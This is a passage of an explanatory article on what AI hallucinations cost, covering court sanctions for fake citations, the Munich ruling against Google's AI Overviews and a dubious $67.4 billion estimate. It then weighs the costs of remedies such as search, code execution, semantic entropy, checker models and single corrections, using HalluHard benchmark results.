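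The fine followed a scale from Oregon's Court of Appeals, which charges $500 to $1,000 for each hallucinated citation, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. Fifteen cases at $500 and eight quotations at $1,000 come to $15,500. The rest of the $110,204 was the brothers' costs and legal fees. The judge ordered the local lawyer, Tim Murphy, to pay 15% of those costs and fees for failing to take a meaningful part in the case, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). Murphy said he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs with the AI citations.

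The total works out to about $4,800 for each fake case or quotation. Looking up any of the 15 fake cases would have exposed it in about a minute. But the judge called the case a "notorious outlier", and the attempted cover-up made it worse. In another Oregon case, a law firm promptly admitted two fake citations and took steps that satisfied the court.

### Who pays for a missed error

In *Couvrette*, the lawyers paid the fine and fees, the client lost her claim, and the brothers' lawyers did the checking that Brigandi had not done. The developer of the AI tool paid nothing, and the court did not identify the tool. The database also lists no tool in 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers.

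Customers of a professional firm may recover part of their loss. Voss reports that Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund in October 2025 for a review that cost about A$440,000, because the review contained fabricated academic references and an invented quotation. Hetzscholdt puts the refund at A$97,587, the final instalment, which would be just over a fifth of the price. The refund doesn't cover the time that readers spent finding the errors.

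A company may also have to pay when its chatbot misinforms a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay one such customer C$812.02 and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

A false answer can also harm people who never used the model and had no chance to check it before others read it. A Munich court considered such a case in May 2026. According to the judgment in LG München I (2026), two publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews linked them to subscription traps and other scams. The software had confused them with unrelated companies, and the first source it gave for the claims was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

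The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews gave different answers, some warning readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

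German law limits a search engine's liability for other people's pages, but the court held that the overview was Google's own statement. The overview evaluated the pages in new words and included claims that appeared on none of them. The publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages over claims the owners had never made, but Google could have compared the overview with its sources.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link themselves. The break-even problem applies here too, because an overview saves a reader perhaps a minute or two, and opening all the links would take longer.

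The court issued a temporary order, called an interim injunction, which *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) discusses. The court did not award damages. The order bars Google from repeating the listed claims about the two companies. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation and must pay 80% of the court costs. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when Connor (2026) reported on it in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

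The injunction corrects errors about two companies, and another company with the same problem would have to bring its own case. If other courts adopt the reasoning, though, developers would have to pay for some of the harm that their errors cause other people, which would give them a reason to prevent such errors in general. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison, similarly argues that because a company would be liable for mistakes in summaries by human writers, excusing it when AI writes them would reward it for replacing the writers. Liability could also lead developers to withhold answers about companies and people that users would find useful.

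### The $67.4 billion figure

Many websites say that AI hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion worldwide in 2024, but they disagree about where the number comes from. Spivack's *The Hidden Cost Crisis* and Four Dots both credit the website AllAboutAI. Parekh's *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight* credits research compiled by Four Dots, and UD's *What Is AI Hallucination?* (2026) credits an analysis by Suprmind. None of them gives a method alongside the figure.

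According to UD, the $67.4 billion total includes wrong decisions, legal disputes, customer complaints, damaged reputations and time spent checking. Adding these up would require records from businesses around the world that separate losses due to hallucinations from all other losses. UD also repeats an estimate that checking and related work cost $14,200 per employee per year. That is more than six times BetterUp's figure of $186 a month, which already overstates the average. Without a method, the $67.4 billion can't be used even as a rough guide.

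### Where errors cost little

People make mistakes too, and a fair comparison has to count them. If q is the probability of an error in work done without the model, using the model is worthwhile when:

S > V + (p − q) × M

In the lawyer's example, suppose that 1% of citations are also wrong when the lawyer finds the cases by hand. The careful read then saves four minutes per citation, however much time an error wastes (M), because the error rate is the same either way. The lookup saves 10 minutes if M is 450 minutes but loses 212 minutes if M is 100 hours.

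Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Nature that academic citations already had "so many inaccuracies" before generative AI, such as misspelled names and wrong years. He considers invented references a different problem. Readers can usually find an article even if its citation has the wrong year, but they can spend a long time looking for one that doesn't exist.

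Many tasks have a small M. Someone who asks for ten talk titles can ignore the nine bad ones, and a wrong answer about a film's release date rarely matters. Other tasks have a small V, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A programmer can run tests on a new function in seconds, and anyone can check a crossword answer against the clue and the crossing letters. A developer of legal software can check every citation in a brief at once against the Free Law Project's collection of more than 18 million.

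The wide use of AI suggests that many users expect it to save them time overall. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. This is weak evidence that AI saves time overall, since a student may save time while a supervisor does the checking.

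## Fixes that cover many errors at once

Software can do much of the checking that users skip. It can look up a fact before the model answers, run a calculation, compare several answers to the same question, or have a second model read the sources. A developer builds such a system once, and it works even on errors that nobody has reported. But every query costs a little more to run, including the many that the model would have answered correctly anyway.

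### Retrieval and web search

Retrieval means fetching documents for the model to read before it answers. When a user asks who OpenAI's chief scientist is, the model writes a search query, and the software around it sends the query to a search engine. The software then adds the best passages to the model's input. A company can search its own documents in the same way. The software often converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when two texts have similar meanings. It then picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

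Web search works very well for arbitrary facts that someone has published. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 got about half of SimpleQA's questions right from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's thinking version reached 95.1% with web search. That is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of the test's questions are probably faulty. Hacks/Hackers reports that search also helped on Google's benchmark, which keeps some questions private so that developers can't train for them.

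Search also helps when facts change. Once a website reports that Jakub Pachocki has become OpenAI's chief scientist, any model that finds the page can give the new answer, however the user words the question.

For exceptions, the result of a search depends on what people have published. A dictionary gives "threw" as the past tense of "throw", but a search for the altered riddle about the cowboy would probably return the original and its trick answer, which the model needs to avoid. Outliers are harder still, because pages rarely cover a situation nobody has met before, though a page stating a general rule may help.

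Search can sometimes show that a question has no answer. Any encyclopedia shows that France was a republic in 1900, so a question about its king that year has no answer. But few pages state that something does not exist, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the right page. A complete register is more useful. For example, one lookup in the npm registry would show that nobody has published a package called "express-fastrouter".

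Models sometimes recognise invented things without help. When Fan and colleagues asked short questions about artworks and research papers, models abstained more often on made-up ones than on real but obscure ones. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls obscure facts a "dangerous middle zone", where a model has seen enough to attempt an answer and fills the gaps with likely details. Search should help most with these facts, because there is usually a page about them.

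### HalluHard with and without search

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because search had nearly solved older tests such as SimpleQA. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. Another model reads the conversation so far and writes two follow-up questions.

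For each of the first three subjects, the researchers used 100 opening questions and sampled up to five claims from every reply. Software then looked up and read the cited sources, including the full text of PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. A true claim with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so the rates are not the percentage of claims that are false. Each programming reply received one verdict, and failed if it installed, imported or called anything that does not exist.

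| Hallucination rate, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2, thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average rate of any model and setting in the paper, at about 30%. Two of the eight rates were slightly higher with search, but both increases could be due to chance. For example, with 600 programming replies per setting, the margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points.

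The largest improvements were on research questions and medical guidelines, perhaps because a model without search has to recall both the right document and its contents. Search reduced faulty references by a larger proportion than unsupported content. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share with unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, nearly nine in ten of its hallucinated claims therefore cited a real source correctly, and a user who checked only whether the source existed would have missed them.

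In one claim, the paper cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but says that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. Only someone who reads the source, or already knows the test, would notice the error.

Some of the trouble arose because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links that search returned. Claude cited fewer research papers and more encyclopedic sources than GPT, so part of its advantage may come from citing pages it could read.

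Models also repeated some of their errors when asked follow-up questions. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply, depending on the model, appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose from one reply to the next in the subjects that required citations, but fell in programming, where conversations tended to move from a broad request to a narrow one.

These rates are for deliberately difficult questions. OpenAI reports hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five models tested with browsing on three sets of long answers. Such tests mostly cover subjects with plenty of material on the web, whereas HalluHard focuses on details found in specialised documents.

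Fan and colleagues published their results in February 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 came out, and newer models may well read sources more carefully. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested this with 204 questions about figures that were missing from a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, handled all of them correctly, while GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. This is encouraging evidence that a strong model can notice when a document lacks the answer, although doing so is easier than summarising a difficult paper accurately.

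### Why search leaves errors behind

If the model does not already know a fact, search helps only if somebody has published it, the software finds the page, and the model reads it correctly. Improving the model's reading does not help if nobody has published the fact. If these three steps succeed 95%, 90% and 95% of the time, search works about 81% of the time.

*HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Abdallah and El-Beltagy, 2025) presents a search-based system for finding invented passages in 14 languages. The system had difficulty in languages with little online coverage. In any language, a search cannot find a birthday that appears only in a family's papers.

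The page can also be wrong. Google's AI Overviews draws on search results, but it still repeated the suggestion to put glue on pizza. A search brings in whatever people have published, including jokes, outdated pages and other models' hallucinations. The model then has to judge which source to trust, and Anand found that even light fine-tuning can weaken that ability.

### Calculators and code

A model can also pass part of a question to other software. To multiply 4,817 by 9,263, it writes a short instruction that the surrounding program recognises and sends to a calculator. The program adds the result, 44,619,871, to the text, and the model continues from there. For more complicated tasks, the model writes code, which the program runs.

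Unlike search, running code doesn't require a page with the answer. A command that counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" works just as well on a word nobody has written before. Code is therefore useful for outliers that follow a known rule, such as a sum with unusually long numbers.

Code can also store an exception once for everyone who uses it. Every fourth year is a leap year, except century years not divisible by 400, such as 1900. A model that follows the simpler pattern would count 29 days from 1 February to 1 March 1900. Standard date-handling code has the exception built in and gives 28. But tools can contain mistakes too. Microsoft Excel includes a 29 February 1900 for compatibility with an older spreadsheet program.

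Running code also exposes many invented functions. Fan and colleagues give the example of "pandas.read_jsonl", which looks like a real command for loading a file but does not exist. Running it produces an error at once, and the model can then look for the correct command. In HalluHard, invented function calls were more common than invented packages or imports, so this simple check covers a large group of errors.

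Running code does not check whether the model has set up the right calculation. If a chatbot uses 28 days as the deadline for an appeal when it is really 14, a date library will compute the wrong date. A calculator also cannot supply a stranger's birthday or the name of a king who never existed. Running the code usually adds little computing time, since a simple calculation takes a tiny fraction of a second, but long programs and repeated attempts can take much more.

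### Comparing several answers

If a model has invented an answer, it will often invent a different one next time. Semantic entropy measures this. The software has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. It usually puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. It then calculates:

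H = −Σ p(m) × ln p(m)

Here p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m, and Σ means adding up over all the meanings. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is zero. If seven give one birthday and three give another, H is about 0.61, and if all ten give different birthdays, it is about 2.30. The developer chooses a threshold above which the system declines to answer or runs a search.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple, related safeguard that compares just two answers. Comparing answers is well suited to arbitrary facts that the model has never learned. It can also reveal that a question has no answer, provided that the model's invented answers vary.

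Measuring the entropy of a model's answers works badly for exceptions. A model that has learned only the regular pattern may write "throwed" all ten times, which gives an entropy of zero. A model that treats an altered riddle as a trick question may give the same trick answer every time. With outliers, the answers may vary, but they may also all rely on the same poor analogy. Low entropy shows that the model is consistent, which is useful evidence only when its usual answer tends to be right.

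Grouping replies by meaning can sometimes recover a correct answer too. In the question about Saint Basil's Cathedral studied by Yeom and colleagues, the model missed the right answer only because its probability was split between several forms of the name. If each first token led to the answer it suggests, about five replies in ten would name the right cathedral and three the wrong one. The software could choose the largest group, which would be the correct one.

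Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and checking every pair for agreement takes 45 comparisons. A developer could start with two answers and generate more only if those disagree, but would miss some errors on which both happened to agree.

### A second model that checks the claims

HalluHard's grading software is one example of a checking system. A language model splits a reply into separate claims, each with its citation. For each claim, it writes a search query, looks at five results, and searches again if it needs more evidence, up to five times. The software downloads the most promising pages and PDFs and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text. The model then checks whether the reference is correct and whether the text supports the claim. If the check is inconclusive, another model with web search takes over.

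Reading full sources improved the checking. SAFE, an older system that relied on the short extracts a search engine displays, agreed with human judgments about content 81.8% of the time. The HalluHard checker, which read full sources, agreed 87.9% of the time, not far below the 92.5% agreement between the two human annotators. But this test covered only about 120 claims from ten replies, all on research questions.

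A checker with this accuracy would raise many false alarms in a model that is usually right. If 50 of 1,000 claims were wrong and the checker misjudged 12% of both the wrong and the correct claims, it would catch 44 wrong claims but also flag 114 correct ones, so fewer than three in ten of its warnings would be justified. Deleting every flagged claim would make the answers more reliable but also remove a lot of true information.

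For arbitrary facts, the checker, like search, depends on somebody having published the evidence. If a source states an exception, the checker can catch it even when the first model fell back on the pattern. It can also flag an invented package or king because no source supports the claim. For outliers, a second model with similar training may make the same mistake, especially without a source to check against.

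Checking claims with software costs much less than having people check them. The two annotators needed around ten hours for the 120 claims. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 in search fees to check all ten replies, plus a larger amount to run the checking model. The total was about a third of what OpenAI's web-search model cost for the same job. Still, a typical reply had about 12 claims, and checking each one may take several searches. Users also wait longer, unless the system shows the answer first and corrects it afterwards.

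### Paying for every query or for every error

A developer pays once to correct a wrong answer, however many people later ask the question. Search and checking cost money on every query that uses them, even when the model would have been right without them. Which approach is cheaper depends mainly on how often the same error comes up.

Suppose search and checking add c dollars to a query, a single correction costs k dollars, and the model gets a share e of its queries wrong. If each error comes up n times on average, N queries contain e × N wrong answers but only e × N / n different errors to correct. Single corrections are cheaper when:

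n > e × k / c

HalluHard's search fees were about one cent per reply, so assume five cents for searching, reading and checking together. For corrections, take the illustrative specialist who costs a developer $255 an hour and needs an hour per error, plus five minutes for each answer read if no user has reported the error:

| Share of queries answered wrongly | Break-even number of repeats, if users report errors | Break-even number of repeats, if the specialist has to find them |
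|---|---|---|
| 5% | 255 | 680 |
| 1% | 51 | 476 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 430 |

If the model gets 5% of queries wrong and users report the errors, correcting them one at a time is cheaper than search only when each error would come up more than 255 times. An error about OpenAI's chief scientist might well come up that often, but one about a stranger's birthday almost certainly won't. Search is therefore the better fix for the many rare errors, while a common one can be worth correcting by hand.

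As the model improves, correcting errors one at a time becomes more competitive with search if users report the errors, because search still costs five cents per query. If the specialist has to find the errors, the break-even point barely falls, because each error takes longer to find.

The formula assumes that both approaches work equally well, and it overstates how well each one works. Model editing often fails on related questions, and models with search still make many unsupported claims on HalluHard. A correction also becomes outdated when the fact changes, while a search can find the new page.

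At five cents per search, searching for every one of 100 million daily queries would cost about $1.8 billion a year, as much as about seven million of the $255 corrections. A developer can lower the bill by searching only when the topic is risky or two of the model's answers disagree. If one query in five triggers a search, the average cost falls to one cent per query, not counting the cost of deciding when to search. But errors that the model repeats confidently may then never trigger a search.

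For some queries, checking the answer costs more than accepting the error. If a five-cent check lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 5% to 2%, it is worth paying for only when an error would do more than about $1.67 of harm. A wrong dose of medicine easily does more harm than that, but a bad suggestion for a talk title probably doesn't. Training a model to abstain is a one-time expense for the developer rather than a charge on each query, but users lose some answers that would have been right.

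Developers can also combine the two approaches by storing individual corrections where retrieval will find them, as Thede and colleagues did with changed facts from Wikidata. If a court changes an appeal deadline, a lawyer can add one checked note to the collection. The note remains available when the developer replaces the model, but someone has to update it when the deadline changes again.
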